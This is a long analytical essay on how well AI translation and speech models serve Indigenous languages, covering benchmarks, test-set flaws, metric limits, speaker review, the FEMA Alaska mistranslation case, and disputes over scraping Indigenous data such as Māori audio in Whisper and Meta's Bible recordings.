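Wiechetek and colleagues used Neurotõlge, a machine translator from the University of Tartu in Estonia, to translate an October 2023 *Guardian* article into South Sámi, and examined the first two paragraphs of the translation. The article reported that campaigners had blocked a main road in Oslo to demand the removal of two wind farms in a South Sámi reindeer-herding area. It said the Norwegian government had itself described the wind farms as a "violation of human rights".

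The translator rendered "main road" as a nonexistent word whose first half means "main" and whose second half means nothing. It left out the word for "demand" and turned the wind farms into "wind powers", so a reader could not tell what the protesters wanted to take down. The word for "government" had the wrong case ending, and the verb "called" was active where South Sámi needed a passive. Wiechetek and colleagues read the result as the Norwegian government accusing others of violating human rights, when the government itself had violated them. In the English, the description also comes from the government, but as an admission of a violation. A South Sámi speaker who read only the translation would learn that Indigenous people had done something in Oslo about wind power, and would probably think the government was on their side.

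This example doesn't establish that errors in the South Sámi corpus caused the translator to invent words. The translator had very little South Sámi to learn from, and invented words look more like the result of too little text than of badly spelled text. Testing this would require training the same translator on a corrected corpus of the same size. The system is also three years old.

### How good are the models of 2026?

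The strongest models now translate some Indigenous languages fairly well, but still much less well than high-resource languages. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) had models translate text through several languages of a region and back, then scored how well the result matched the original. Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored 91.0 on high-resource languages and 75.4 on low-resource languages of Africa and South America. The next best model on the low-resource group, Alibaba's Qwen3.5, scored 43.7. In April 2026, how well AI worked for speakers of these languages therefore depended heavily on which company's model they chose.

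*M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) tested 53 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, between March and July 2026. The tests covered 30 languages, including Quechua, Guarani and Fijian. Each model translated English sentences into these languages and back, and smaller models judged how much of the meaning remained. On the 50 hardest sentences, the models' overall scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.82 out of 1.

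Burkert and colleagues found that translation quality depended mostly on how much text in a language is on the web. The correlation between translation quality and the logarithm of a language's share of Common Crawl was 0.86. English makes up 41% of Common Crawl and Fijian about 0.0001%. A logarithmic relationship means that each tenfold increase in text brings roughly the same improvement. The amount of Fijian text might grow tenfold, but the amount in a language with a few hundred speakers almost certainly couldn't. They also found that the gap between languages is narrowing with each new generation of models, so better models can make up for some of the missing text.

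Translating a sentence into another language and back tests only whether its meaning is preserved. A model that wrote the unwanted "I own red trousers" in South Sámi and translated it back as "I have red trousers" would get full marks. M-GATE therefore also has a grammar test, in which models judge whether sentences are correct. The best model scored 0.36 on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and models mostly erred by accepting bad sentences. This suggests that they would accept the "own" construction too. It doesn't mean that they get most everyday grammar wrong, because the linguists deliberately chose sentences that are difficult for current models.

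M-GATE includes only languages with a settled spelling and a recognised authority on grammar, and Burkert and colleagues consider Quechua and Guarani borderline. Most Indigenous languages would not qualify. They also tend to have less text than Quechua or Guarani, so models probably perform worse on them than these results suggest. Models released since July may do better.

For languages with almost no text online, a language model can also use a separate translator. Zamir and colleagues built an Inuktitut translator that scored about 4 BLEU points higher than a commercial system. A language model's answers were about 14% more accurate when the questions were translated into English and the answers translated back than when the model was asked directly in Inuktitut.

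### Can a grammar book replace a corpus?

A developer can also put a grammar and a word list into the prompt and ask the model to translate with them. *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book* (Tanzer, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) tested this on Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no text on the web. The best model of the time scored 45.8 on chrF when translating into Kalamang, and a person who had learned from the same materials scored 57.0.

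That result was impressive for a language the model had hardly seen, but the book's grammar explanations may have contributed little to it. In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* (2024), Aycock and colleagues tested the explanations separately from the translated example sentences and found that nearly all of the benefit came from the examples. The book was in effect a very small parallel corpus that a linguist had checked with speakers.

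With a grammar book, a developer needs a few hundred pages of text instead of millions of words, but every page has to be accurate. Many languages have no such book, and the developer still needs a test set to measure translation quality. Newer models accept much longer prompts and may use the book's explanations better. Even so, *The Constitution Speaks Nheengatu* (2026), which cites the grammar-book research, presents a pipeline for building a Nheengatu corpus.

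### Does missing consent make a model worse?

A community's permission can't affect training directly. If two developers train the same model in the same way on identical copies of a corpus, they will get equally good models, even if only one has the community's agreement.

Missing consent could lower performance only indirectly, by affecting which texts the developer gets and who checks them. In the South Sámi corpus, for example, the texts that needed no agreement were mostly translations. But a company could pay speakers to fix faults, such as the spaces in the Quechua words, without asking any community for permission, and the model would improve as much as if the company had asked.

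No study seems to have compared models trained with and without a community's consent. The closest evidence is the Basque experiment, though it relied on publishers' permission rather than a community's. Artetxe and colleagues used only text under Creative Commons licences, which allow reuse, and got about the same results as with ordinary web crawls. So restricting a corpus to openly licensed text need not reduce performance much, at least where a language has newspapers that publish under such licences.

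Other results show that consent and good performance don't always occur together. IBM's researchers had the writers' consent for both of their translators, yet the Nheengatu translator performed far better than the Guarani Mbya one. Training on crawled pages improved the Māori model, though the pages' authors had mostly written them for other purposes.

Asking for permission can lower a model's scores, because some people will refuse and the developer will have less text. Performance closely follows the amount of data, so that loss could easily outweigh the benefit of better-chosen text. A developer who cares only about benchmark scores therefore has a reason to involve speakers, but not necessarily to ask for their consent.

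## How would a developer know that a model works badly?

A developer who doesn't read a language has to judge a model by its scores on a test set. Those scores mislead if the test resembles the training text too closely, if the training data included the answers, or if the answers are wrong. Many Indigenous languages have no public test set.

### Test text from the same source

The easiest way to make a test set is to shuffle all the available sentence pairs and set some aside. Most test sentences then come from the same books as sentences in the training data and share their names and spellings. A model can do well on this test and still fail on text from other sources.

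The way the test data were chosen may partly explain why IBM's Nheengatu translator scored much higher than its Guarani Mbya one. *The Constitution Speaks Nheengatu* notes that the Nheengatu test set was a random sample from the same corpus as the training data, whereas IBM's researchers split the Guarani Mbya data by source.

That paper reports how its team's own Nheengatu translator performed on three kinds of text, measured with chrF++, a version of chrF that also counts matching words and pairs of words. Translating from Portuguese, the model scored 64.5 on sentences from the same kinds of source as its training data, mainly dictionaries. It scored 47.5 on conversation between people whose speech was not in the training data, and 32.8 on articles of Brazil's constitution that the team had held back. Copying out the Portuguese unchanged would score 13.8 on those articles. Legal sentences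 are longer and harder, so unfamiliarity accounts for only part of the drop. But even the legal score overstates how well the model handles unfamiliar text, because the model had trained on the rest of the same translated constitution.

An earlier version of the model, trained only on written text, scored 23 on conversation. After the team added 3,408 sentence pairs, a third of them transcribed speech, that score rose to 47. Scores on written text changed by less than a point, so a developer who tested only on written text would have missed both the problem and the improvement. Language identifiers similarly score far better on clean sentences than on web text.

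### Test text in the training data

Sometimes test sentences end up in the training data. Removing identical pairs does not fully prevent this, because two dictionaries may print the same Nheengatu example with different Portuguese translations. When the Nheengatu team removed test items whose Nheengatu text overlapped with the training data, the score fell from 64.5 to 62.1.

That is a small drop, but the team knew where every sentence in its corpus came from. Developers who train on web crawls know much less about their data. Kreutzer and colleagues cite an audit that found benchmark data in C4, a large English web corpus. Any test set published online may end up in the next crawl, and in a small language 2,000 test sentences could be a noticeable share of what the crawler finds.

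### Errors in translated tests

Developers of multilingual benchmarks usually write or choose English sentences and have them translated. FLORES+, one of the most widely used of these benchmarks, covers over 200 languages, and its developers set a quality threshold of 90%. Taguchi, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Languages Still Left Behind*, had a native speaker check the first 50 sentences in each of four languages. Of the four, Jinghpaw, which the Kachin people of northern Myanmar speak, best fits the definition of an Indigenous language.

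| Language | Correct sentences, of 50 | Sentences with critical errors | Quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 34 | 4 | 76% |
| Asante Twi | 27 | 0 | 70% |
| South Azerbaijani | 12 | 1 | 64% |
| Jinghpaw | 1 | 13 | 40% |

The quality score gives each sentence three points if it is correct, two if it has minor errors, one if it has major errors and none if it has critical errors, then divides the total by the maximum possible. FLORES's developers never published their formula, so the 40% is not strictly comparable with their 90%. Only one person checked each language, so some of the judgements may also reflect personal taste. But a critical error destroys the meaning of a sentence. For example, where the English has police asking protesters to move back on to the pavement, the Jinghpaw version has them telling people to move sideways and organise the houses blocking the way.

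The English sentences caused some of the trouble. Jinghpaw has no widely accepted term for a pit stop in motor racing, and no native word for spring, because Kachin State does not have four seasons.

Taguchi and colleagues then trained Meta's NLLB-200 translation model further on Jinghpaw folk tales and histories. The table shows chrF++ scores for translating English into Jinghpaw.

| Model | Stories | Textbook dialogues | FLORES+ |
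|---|---|---|---|
| NLLB-200 as released | 25.9 | 43.0 | 36.0 |
| After training on stories | 35.0 | 48.2 | 24.1 |

A developer who looked only at FLORES+ would discard the second model, although it translates dialogue better. The gain on stories is weaker evidence, because the test stories came from the same collection as the training text. Some of the loss on FLORES+ may be real, since a model learns little about motor racing from folk tales, but if the rest of the Jinghpaw test is as bad as the sample, nobody can tell how much.

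Other researchers have started to repair FLORES. Taguchi and colleagues mention a 2024 project that corrected it for four African languages.

### Languages with no test

As of August 2026, Nheengatu was not in FLORES+ and had no public translation benchmark. None of the five translation contests run by AmericasNLP, a workshop on Indigenous languages of the Americas, had included it. OmniTranslate, an open translation model, lists Nheengatu among its languages but reports no test of it, so a user has no way to know how well, if at all, the model translates it.

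Kreutzer and colleagues call this problem "representation washing". A dataset or model that lists hundreds of languages creates a sense of progress, even if the text behind many of them is useless. A developer who trained on mC4 could truthfully say that the training data had a Hawaiian section, though much of that section was in Twi. Funders and researchers may then decide that Hawaiian needs no more work. If a model trained on junk performs badly, people may instead conclude that the language is too hard.

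Pine and the two language organisations add that companies may demonstrate a tool to a community in English when it works much worse in the community's own language. They warn that exaggerated claims draw money away from community language programmes. They also object that Meta released its speech models without consulting speakers of the Indigenous languages involved.

Listing a badly supported language can still be useful if the developer is open about the poor support. Kreutzer and colleagues suggest publishing a quality score and known problems for each language, and not releasing corpora that contain almost none of the language they are labelled as.

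### Two spellings of a red dictionary

Even a correct test set can produce misleading scores, because BLEU and chrF compare strings of letters. South Sámi writers often type *ø* in Norway and *ä* in Sweden instead of the standard *ö* and *æ*. Suppose that the reference translation is *rööpses baakoegærja*, "red dictionary", and that three models produce the following:

| Output | Meaning | Words matched | chrF | chrF++ |
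|---|---|---|---|---|
| *rööpses baakoegærja* | red dictionary | 2 of 2 | 100 | 100 |
| *røøpses baakoegärja* | red dictionary | 0 of 2 | 61 | 46 |
| *rööpses måvhkah* | red trousers | 1 of 2 | 32 | 30 |

To calculate chrF, a program removes the spaces and compares every run of one to six characters with the reference. In the second row, 15 of the 18 single letters match, as do 12 of the 17 pairs, and so on down to 6 of the 13 runs of six. The average is 61%. (When the output and the reference differ in length, the formula also weights missing text more heavily than extra text.)

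A score based on whole words ranks the translation that says "trousers" above the one that correctly says "dictionary". A score based on characters ranks them in the right order, but still takes 39 points off the correct translation for a spelling difference that would hardly trouble a South Sámi reader. This example is close to the worst case, since few people would use both *ø* and *ä*, though a model trained on text from both countries might. Character scores also work better for languages that build long words from many parts, because BLEU counts a whole word as an error when only its ending is wrong. Dhawan and colleagues give this as their reason for using chrF++.

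For South Sámi, a developer could fix most of this by converting *ø* to *ö* and *ä* to *æ* in both texts before scoring. Nheengatu is harder, because at least four spelling traditions are in use and the team behind the translator treats none as authoritative. In its training data, 70% of the running text consists of words that appear with more than one pattern of accents. One output that differed from the reference mainly in its accents and nasal marks scored only 42.

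The scores have other flaws. The Nheengatu team calculated that an output repeating the correct translation three times would still score 71 on chrF++. The team's model was more faithful to the Portuguese than the human reference in at least 3 of 20 legal passages. It lost points for correctly translating "sixty" where the reference had "65".

AmericasNLP held a contest in 2025 to find better automatic scores for translations from Spanish into Guarani, Bribri and Nahuatl. *FUSE* (2025), one of the entries, compares how words sound and what they mean. To know whether such a score works, researchers need to compare it with speakers' judgements.

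### What a review by speakers involves

Speakers often disagree with the automatic scores. According to the Nheengatu paper, IBM's researchers found that their translators' scores differed substantially from speakers' judgments of how useful the translators were. *Ibom NLP* (2025) compared two systems that translate minority languages of Nigeria into English: Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and an older translation model trained further on those languages. For Anaang and Efik, most speakers preferred the older model, by more than 20 points, but the two systems scored about equally on SSA-COMET, an automatic metric developed for African languages.

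Translation researchers often skip human evaluation, even when their work needs it. *Pearmut* (2026) examined 108 papers on translation between any languages, all from three major conferences in 2025. It judged that 81 of them needed human evaluation, and 55 of those had none.

Artemova and colleagues describe in a tutorial how a 2025 translation contest ran such a review for several languages, including Kenyan Maasai. They list the main steps as recruiting raters and checking their qualifications, deciding how to handle dialects and scripts, and controlling the quality of the ratings. The raters then mark errors in each translation and give it an overall score. Having them compare the output with the original text, as the Nheengatu team plans to do, avoids penalising a model for mistakes in the reference translation.

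The raters need some training. Wiechetek and colleagues warn that bilingual readers easily overlook errors in content. For example, someone who has just read that Norway violated human rights may not notice that someone else is the violator in the South Sámi translation. As a safeguard, another speaker who has not seen the original could explain what the translation means.

The *Ibom NLP* review used three native speakers per language and 50 test sentences. Rating two systems this way would take 300 ratings per language, or ten hours of speakers' time in total at two minutes per rating. Fifty sentences are enough to expose an unusable model but too few to tell which of two similar models is better. If speakers accept 40 of the 50, the true acceptance rate could plausibly be from 67% to 89%.

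Ten hours of work costs a company very little, but a small language has few people who can do it. Taguchi and colleagues could find only one qualified checker per language, and they stopped at 50 sentences because the work was slow. The best judges of South Sámi are probably already busy as teachers, translators and journalists. If ten developers each released four models a year and asked for ten hours per model, they would need 400 hours, or about ten weeks of full-time work. It would make more sense for the developers to pay for one panel together, which could publish its ratings and keep the test sentences private so they don't end up in training data. Pine and the language organisations would also want to know whether the reviewers have their community's authority to do this.

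### Disaster aid in Alaska

In September 2022, the remnants of Typhoon Merbok damaged homes along Alaska's west coast. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) hired a California company, Accent on Languages, to translate instructions for claiming aid. The translations were meant to be in Central Yup'ik, which has about 10,000 speakers in the region, and Iñupiaq, which has about 3,000.

In January 2023 KYUK, the public radio station in Bethel, reported that speakers could not understand the translations. According to its report, *Lost in translation* (2023), the words "State News Desk" had been translated as a sentence about a dog running away from a curtain. Iñupiaq uses the Latin alphabet, but at least one "Iñupiaq" brochure was in the syllabic script of Inuktitut, and two Inuktitut speakers in Canada could not understand it either.

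The evidence suggests that the Yup'ik documents were copied from a book, although some people believe AI produced these texts. Thiessen (2023), in *‘Your husband is a polar bear, skinny’*, reported for the Associated Press that the linguist Gary Holton searched the online archive of the Alaska Native Language Center and found phrase after phrase from the documents in a single book. The book contains field notes that Ekaterina Rubtsova made in the 1940s on Russia's Chukotka Peninsula, where people speak related languages. Holton concluded that somebody had taken words from the book and put them in a random order.

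A model trained on Rubtsova's notes could also have reproduced them, as IBM's Bible-trained translators did with whole verses, but copying from the book would have been much easier than training one. It is less clear how the mistakes in the brochure happened, because translation software for Inuktitut existed by then, and a script converter like the one in the Quebec prison case could also have produced syllabics. The company's chief executive declined to explain them. FEMA's slides on the case mention "issues of timeliness and quality control" but don't mention AI.

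Nobody who could read the texts checked them before FEMA sent them out, whatever had produced them. A FEMA spokesman thought the Iñupiaq looked like hieroglyphics, yet the agency sent translations to at least two radio stations and two newspapers. Holton needed less than 30 seconds to see that someone had copied the Yup'ik forms, according to High Country News' *How Alaska Natives are underserved by emergency translation services*. The company refunded the $3,385.13 it had charged for the Yup'ik and Iñupiaq work. FEMA said nobody was denied aid because of the errors. The Department of Homeland Security's civil rights office later opened an investigation, according to KYUK's *FEMA under civil rights investigation after ‘unintelligible’ disaster relief application information* (2023).

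FEMA says it now uses only Alaska-based companies for Alaska Native languages and requires a second review of every translation. After Typhoon Halong in October 2025, a Minneapolis company that combines AI with human translators began recruiting Yup'ik and Iñupiaq speakers. FEMA declined to tell High Country News whether it planned to hire the company, and did not directly answer questions about its rules on AI (*Can AI translate Native languages in times of disaster*).

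## What happened when data was taken without consent?

Taking language data without permission may break the law, breach a publisher's terms, or go against the wishes of the people who speak the language. A copyright holder can sue, and a publisher can enforce its terms. A community that neither holds the copyright nor publishes the data can usually only object, ask for deletion and refuse the next request. In the best-documented cases, the communities' objections are clear, but the publishers' terms are often uncertain and no court seems to have ruled.

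### Three cases around the Algonquian dictionaries

Speakers of Algonquian languages, which include Cree, Innu and Atikamekw, live between Canada's Atlantic coast and the Rocky Mountains. For more than 20 years, the Algonquian Dictionaries and Language Resources project has kept dictionaries, verb guides and recordings for them on shared servers, because few communities could maintain such sites alone. Linguists and Indigenous editors write the content. The project supports 12 dictionaries, in which people look up over a million words a year, and its atlas has 25,108 sound files from 68 speakers. The project has described three attempts to collect its data in 2023 but has not named the people involved.

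One request came from linguists at a European university who used AI to study how word forms change. Most of their data was from Indo-European languages, and they wanted Algonquian verb guides and a dictionary of Proto-Algonquian, the reconstructed ancestor of the family, to make their results less biased. They asked for the files or permission to scrape the site, and whether they could put the data in a database they might publish. After several messages and a video call, they drafted a restrictive agreement that respected OCAP, the First Nations data principles. The Indigenous group still refused because of what some computer scientists had done. The linguists accepted this and left Algonquian languages out of their research.

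A team of computer scientists wanted to build a translator for an Algonquian language. Their professor had already tried to recruit organisations and Indigenous scholars who work on the language, but they replied that they were not interested in AI and machine translation at the time. In March 2023 the professor's students asked the dictionary project for full access to the language's databases, and the project told them to get permission from the language group. Instead, the team extracted all of the dictionary's example sentences in three languages, which the site did not offer to the public in that form, and used them for machine learning experiments.

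In October 2023 the team presented the work at a conference, cited the dictionary as the source and claimed to have collaborated with the Indigenous group. One of the dictionary's Indigenous editors attended the conference and noticed. The organisations concerned and the four editors then wrote to the team, asking it to delete the data everywhere, including backups, and to stop calling the work a collaboration. Whether the team complied is not public. Deleting the sentences would not change a model already trained on them.

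The team clearly breached community norms, because it had asked the project for consent and knew it didn't have it. If it had never contacted the project, it could reasonably have argued that anyone can read the dictionary for free and that it credited the source. Whether it breached the project's terms is less clear, because the project only put up notices against data mining afterwards. The team may also have infringed copyright, depending on the country and its exceptions for research.

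The linguists had asked politely, but they were refused because of the computer scientists' behaviour and got nothing. The computer scientists got their data and a conference paper. Neither team offered any payment.

In the third case, which apparently didn't involve AI, a web design company offered to improve the look of an oral stories site that an Indigenous institution had built with the project between 2010 and 2013. The company scraped the audio, video and text in three languages from the public pages, rebuilt the database with many mistakes and put it on a commercial server whose terms nobody seems to know. The institution paid a large sum for this, probably about ten times what a proper update would have cost.

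The institution formally consented by signing a contract, but the person who signed it judged the site by its appearance and did not know about the carefully organised database behind it. The institution agreed to a new design without understanding what it might lose. If crawlers collect the new site, they will also collect its mistakes.

The project has since halted work on search optimisation, access for other programmers' software and open access. It has started tracking bots and has posted notices prohibiting data mining and scraping on its dictionaries and verb apps. The first version of the notice prohibited these "without permission", but the staff realised they had no time to handle requests and consult every group. The notice now bans both outright, which constrains researchers who respect it but does not stop scrapers that ignore it unless the project also blocks them.

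### Whisper and the Māori recordings

OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recognition model, in September 2022. According to *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2022), the researchers trained it on 680,000 hours of transcribed audio from the web. Of these, 117,000 hours were in 96 languages other than English, and 125,000 hours paired speech in other languages with English translations. The researchers filtered out duplicates, transcripts that were probably machine-generated and transcripts that did not match the audio. Their account of the data processing includes no step for asking permission.

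The main objection came from Te Hiku Media, a broadcaster that belongs to five Māori tribes in the far north of New Zealand and builds its own speech software. In *OpenAI’s Whisper is another case study in Colonisation*, Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues (2023) called a single model's ability to transcribe many languages ground-breaking. But in a passage quoted by Willison (2023), they asked where OpenAI had got its Indigenous data, and who had given it access and the right to make something from the data and release it. They put the amount of Māori in the training data at 1,381 hours.

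Some of those hours may not be in Māori. OpenAI used one program to identify the language of the audio and another to identify the language of the transcript. If the two disagreed, it dropped the recording unless the transcript was in English, in which case it kept the pair as an example of translation into English. An English video that the first program mistook for Māori would therefore have counted as Māori speech with an English translation.

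A low rate of such mistakes could account for all 1,381 hours. Radford and colleagues' figures leave about 438,000 hours of English speech with English transcripts, so the program would have had to label only about one English hour in 320 as Māori. The 1,381 hours is also a large amount compared with what Māori organisations had. Te Hiku Media holds the largest archive in New Zealand's tribal radio network, and Leoni, Steven and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies*, report that the training data for its own Māori recogniser started at about 400 hours.

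If much of the audio was really English, OpenAI took less Māori speech than its critics thought, but it also taught its model less accurately what Māori sounds like. Only OpenAI can check how much was English, because it has not released the recordings. It also did not publish its training and data processing code, so the developers of *OLMoASR* (2025), an open model of the same kind, had to reconstruct the process as best they could.

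On Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, the user mmitchell proposed in *Māori language governance & removal* to work with Māori to clarify how developers could use their data, and to retrain Whisper without it. Another user replied that only OpenAI could retrain the models because only OpenAI had the data, and suggested instead blocking the label that sets Whisper to transcribe in Māori. Everyone who runs the model would have to do this separately, and it would hide what the model had learned without removing it. It would also stop Māori speakers from using Whisper in their own language, which Te Hiku Media had not asked for.

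Mahelona joined the discussion to say that the critics wanted to know what the data was, where it came from and how OpenAI had obtained it, not to get access to it. Mahelona asked the same questions about FLEURS, a test set that OpenAI had used to evaluate Whisper. Those answers were easy to find because the developers of FLEURS had published a paper explaining that native speakers read translated sentences aloud. Developers can therefore document a speech collection in about a hundred languages well enough to answer such questions, although FLEURS is far smaller than Whisper's training data.

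OpenAI did not respond when Context, the Thomson Reuters Foundation's news site, asked it to comment for *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns their languages*, and it does not seem to have answered the questions since. Context described the ownership of scraped data as a legal grey area. OpenAI has not named the websites it scraped, so it is also impossible to tell whether it broke any of their terms.

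Te Hiku Media's chief executive, Peter-Lucas Jones, told Context that "it is up to Māori to decide whether Siri should speak Māori". Te Hiku Media has turned down several companies that wanted to commercialise its data, so it might well have refused OpenAI too if OpenAI had asked. Jones thought that generative AI could help to revive Indigenous languages, but he objected to an outside company deciding for Māori.

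Karaitiana Taiuru, a Māori ethicist, similarly compared data to land and natural resources in comments to Context. But on a personal blog, Taiuru calls Māori perhaps the biggest culprits in commercialising the language. Taiuru's examples include an online Māori dictionary that charges its users, and people who coined Māori terms for Android phones and Samsung printers but did not share them. In Taiuru's view, nobody speaks out about this until it threatens a Māori-owned business. This suggests that Māori would not all agree on which uses of their language are acceptable, though it does not justify what OpenAI did.

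### Meta's recordings of the New Testament

The dispute over Meta's speech models is easier to check, because Meta named its sources. In *Scaling Speech Technology to 1,000+ Languages*, Pratap, Tjandra and colleagues (2023) took recordings of the New Testament from three sources: bible.com, a site they call "goto bible", and Faith Comes By Hearing, a nonprofit in New Mexico that distributes audio Bibles. They collected 1,626 recordings in 1,362 languages, totalling 55,000 hours. They trained models to transcribe and produce speech in the 1,107 languages for which they could match audio to text well enough. In 54 languages, their recogniser made less than half as many errors as Whisper, so the recordings were valuable.

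In their statement, last revised in June 2026, Pine, the First Peoples' Cultural Council and the Endangered Languages Project accuse Meta of building synthetic voices for four Indigenous languages of Canada from scraped Faith Comes By Hearing recordings. Pratap and colleagues confirm that they used Faith Comes By Hearing as a source. The statement does not name the four languages, which makes that part of the accusation harder to check. Pratap and colleagues report their synthetic-voice results by region, and their North America group contains 144 languages.

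The charge that Meta broke the supplier's terms is plausible but unproven. Faith Comes By Hearing's *License* (2021) covers developers who build Bible apps with its software. They must offer the content free, act in line with the organisation's statement of faith and use the recordings "in a way that brings glory to God". Their users may listen for personal, non-commercial purposes, and any other use needs further consent. Downloading the recordings in bulk to train speech models would not fit these terms.

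However, Faith Comes By Hearing also signs separate agreements that let some partners do more. Pratap and colleagues describe their sources without mentioning such an agreement or ruling one out. Pine and the two language organisations cite a different page of terms, which may be stricter, and they are right to call the breach "apparent". If Meta did break the terms, Faith Comes By Hearing and the owners of the translations would have to enforce them, and the people who read the text aloud may have no say.

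Pine and the organisations also say that Meta released the models without the knowledge or permission of the people whose voices it had used. Pratap and colleagues describe downloading the recordings but don't mention contacting the readers, which is consistent with this claim. They could not find a speaker for most of the languages in their test for religious bias. They did not require the people who rated the synthetic voices to speak the language, except for English, and relied on speech recognition software to check that the words were right.

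One detail of the statement by Pine and the organisations is unsupported. They write that Meta's researchers themselves reported consulting no Indigenous communities or speakers, and they cite a section 2.3. The 2023 version of Meta's paper has no such section, and the link appears to lead to a different article. Meta may still have consulted nobody, but Pine and the organisations seem to have presented an inference as Meta's admission.

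The synthetic voices are the most serious part of the case. Nearly all the recordings have a single reader, and Pratap and colleagues built each voice from one recording. Anyone who downloads a model can therefore use it to read any text aloud in a recognisable person's voice. The readers had presumably agreed to record scripture for listeners. According to Pine and the organisations, communities worry that people will use AI to produce offensive material in their languages or to imitate their members, especially those who have died. Meta cannot recall the copies because it released the models openly.

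Speech recognition carries much less of this risk because a recogniser does not reproduce the reader's voice. Meta could have released only the recognisers and held back each synthetic voice until the reader or the community agreed. Contacting readers in over 1,000 languages would have been a huge task, but Meta did not have to release every voice at once.

Meta has defended its choice of data only in general terms. When the models came out, Premier Christian News quoted a company statement that described the recordings as "publicly available". Meta could therefore get them, but it may not have had permission to train on them or imitate the readers. Meta does not seem to have replied publicly to the 2026 statement.

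Meta has collected some of its later data differently. *Omnilingual ASR* presents a speech recogniser for more than 1,600 languages, over 500 of which no earlier system had covered. For languages with little or no digital presence, Meta worked with local organisations that recruited and paid native speakers. TechRepublic's *Meta Expands AI Speech Recognition to 1,600+ Languages* lists Mozilla's Common Voice and Lanfrica/NaijaVoices among the partners.

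This is an improvement, since speakers hired by a local organisation at least know they are being recorded and can turn the job down. But it applies only to the commissioned recordings, which Meta combined with existing public datasets. Meta has also published the commissioned recordings, so the speakers needed to understand that other companies could use them too. The new project does not help the people whose readings Meta used for the 2023 voices, which it does not seem to have withdrawn.

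Developers can also avoid the dispute over terms without giving up Bible recordings. *OpenBibleTTS* (2026) used only recordings from the Open Bible platform, and included each language only after checking that its collection had a Creative Commons licence allowing people to share and adapt it. Such a licence allows the synthetic voices to be released without breaking the publisher's terms. But the licence comes from the publisher, and someone who recorded a reading and was happy for churches to copy it may not have imagined a synthetic version of their voice.

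### Old recordings and new scrapers

Archives often hold recordings, such as Fewkes's wax cylinders, whose speakers can no longer be asked for consent. Later speakers may have agreed only to help a linguist write a grammar, not to let anyone use the recording for any purpose. The collector or the archive may own the recording, while the speaker's family and community claim a say over the stories and the voice on it. These claims can all be valid, so an archive can have a legal right to share a recording and still wrong the family by doing so.

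One response is to agree on each use separately. Te Hiku Media and RNZ, New Zealand's public broadcaster, did this for a group of recordings they call *taonga*, or treasures. Nobody may rebroadcast or reuse them in any form the parties have not agreed to. The conditions also provide for a review of how well the software handles dialects and names that are no longer in use. With this approach, an archive can let a trusted group transcribe its recordings without opening them to every developer. But someone has to negotiate each use, and the Algonquian project had no staff to spare for that.

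*Seeking Indigenous Data Sovereignty in the Age of Data Scraping* (2026), an article about the Digital Archive of Indigenous Language Persistence, describes the collection of data for language models as a problem for all digital archives and open-source projects. It places scraping bots in a longer history of extractive language documentation, in which outsiders took what they needed and left. The comparison is fair in one respect, since in both cases the collector decides what the material is for. But a linguist with a tape recorder had to meet the speaker, who could refuse to talk, whereas scrapers take data without any negotiation.

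Pine and the language organisations advise communities to publish terms of use and protect online data against scraping, or to consider restricting public access to some or all of it. Terms of use are easy to publish, but they only work on people who read and respect them. Requiring a login keeps out simple bots, but it also deters learners who want to look up one word, and somebody has to approve the accounts. Taking recordings offline protects them best from future crawls, but relatives who live far away lose access to them.

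Closing an archive can also make misuse harder to detect. Gary Holton traced phrases in Alaska's garbled Yup'ik aid instructions to old field notes by searching an online archive. If the archive had been offline, the company behind the instructions might not have found the notes, but Holton would have had a harder time tracing the phrases to them. It would probably make sense for most archives to keep dictionaries and teaching texts open and restrict recordings of identifiable people, though communities may have good reasons to choose differently.

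The law offers archives and communities only limited help. Michael Running Wolf, who founded the nonprofit Indigenous in AI, told Context that federally recognised tribes in the United States can restrict data collection on their reservations. That authority does not extend beyond the reservation, so tribes cannot use it to stop a company from copying a recording from a university's website. Running Wolf added that companies have no legal obligation to pay communities for their data or to give them access to what has been collected. The United Nations' Global Digital Compact, adopted in 2024, covers AI but contained no protections for Indigenous data, Spotted Elk reported for the news site Grist.

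## Who can consent to the use of a language's data?

A person who records a story can usually agree to its use, and a publisher can license a schoolbook, but nobody can give permission for a whole language. Generations of speakers made its words and grammar, and copyright covers only particular works in it.

The Tasmanian Aboriginal Centre asked Wikipedia to remove an article on palawa kani, a language revived from the remains of six to twelve extinct Tasmanian ones. According to Language Magazine's *Wikipedia Rejects Copyright Claims to palawa kani*, the Centre claimed to own the entire language, and Wikipedia refused to remove the article. The community's policy was to withhold information until Aboriginal people knew the language well. In Global Voices' *The Internet Presents Opportunities and Challenges for Revitalizing Tasmania's Aboriginal Language* (2017), a representative complained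 that nobody had asked permission, most of the article was wrong and some of it came from the language programme's own materials.

Copyright law could have dealt only with the last complaint. A worksheet's author can stop people copying it, but not using the words in it. This limit also protects speakers, because an organisation that owned palawa kani could sue an Aboriginal poet for writing in it.

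The archive, the speaker's family and the community may each have a claim to even a single old recording. A developer who gets the archive's permission may have all the consent the law requires without asking anyone who speaks the language.

### Free, prior and informed consent

The claim that developers should ask a people, and not only individuals, rests mostly on free, prior and informed consent, which is agreement given without pressure, before the act, and with knowledge of what the act involves.

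AI training makes each condition of free, prior and informed consent hard to meet. Consent is not very free if a company will fund a language school only in exchange for the archive. It is not prior if a crawler collected the text years ago. Someone who told a linguist a story in 1975 could not have given informed consent to voice cloning. Even today, it is hard to inform people properly when the developer doesn't know what later users will do with a model. At a minimum, the people asked for consent would need to know whether the developer plans to release the model openly.

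The principle's best-known statement is the Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which the United Nations (2007) adopted with 143 countries in favour. Canada, New Zealand, the United States and Australia voted against it but later endorsed it. These articles matter most for language data:

| Article | What it provides |
|---|---|
| 11 | States must offer redress for cultural, intellectual, religious and spiritual property taken without free, prior and informed consent |
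| 13 | Peoples may revitalise, use, develop and pass on their languages, oral traditions and literatures |
| 18 | Peoples take part in decisions that affect their rights, through representatives they choose themselves |
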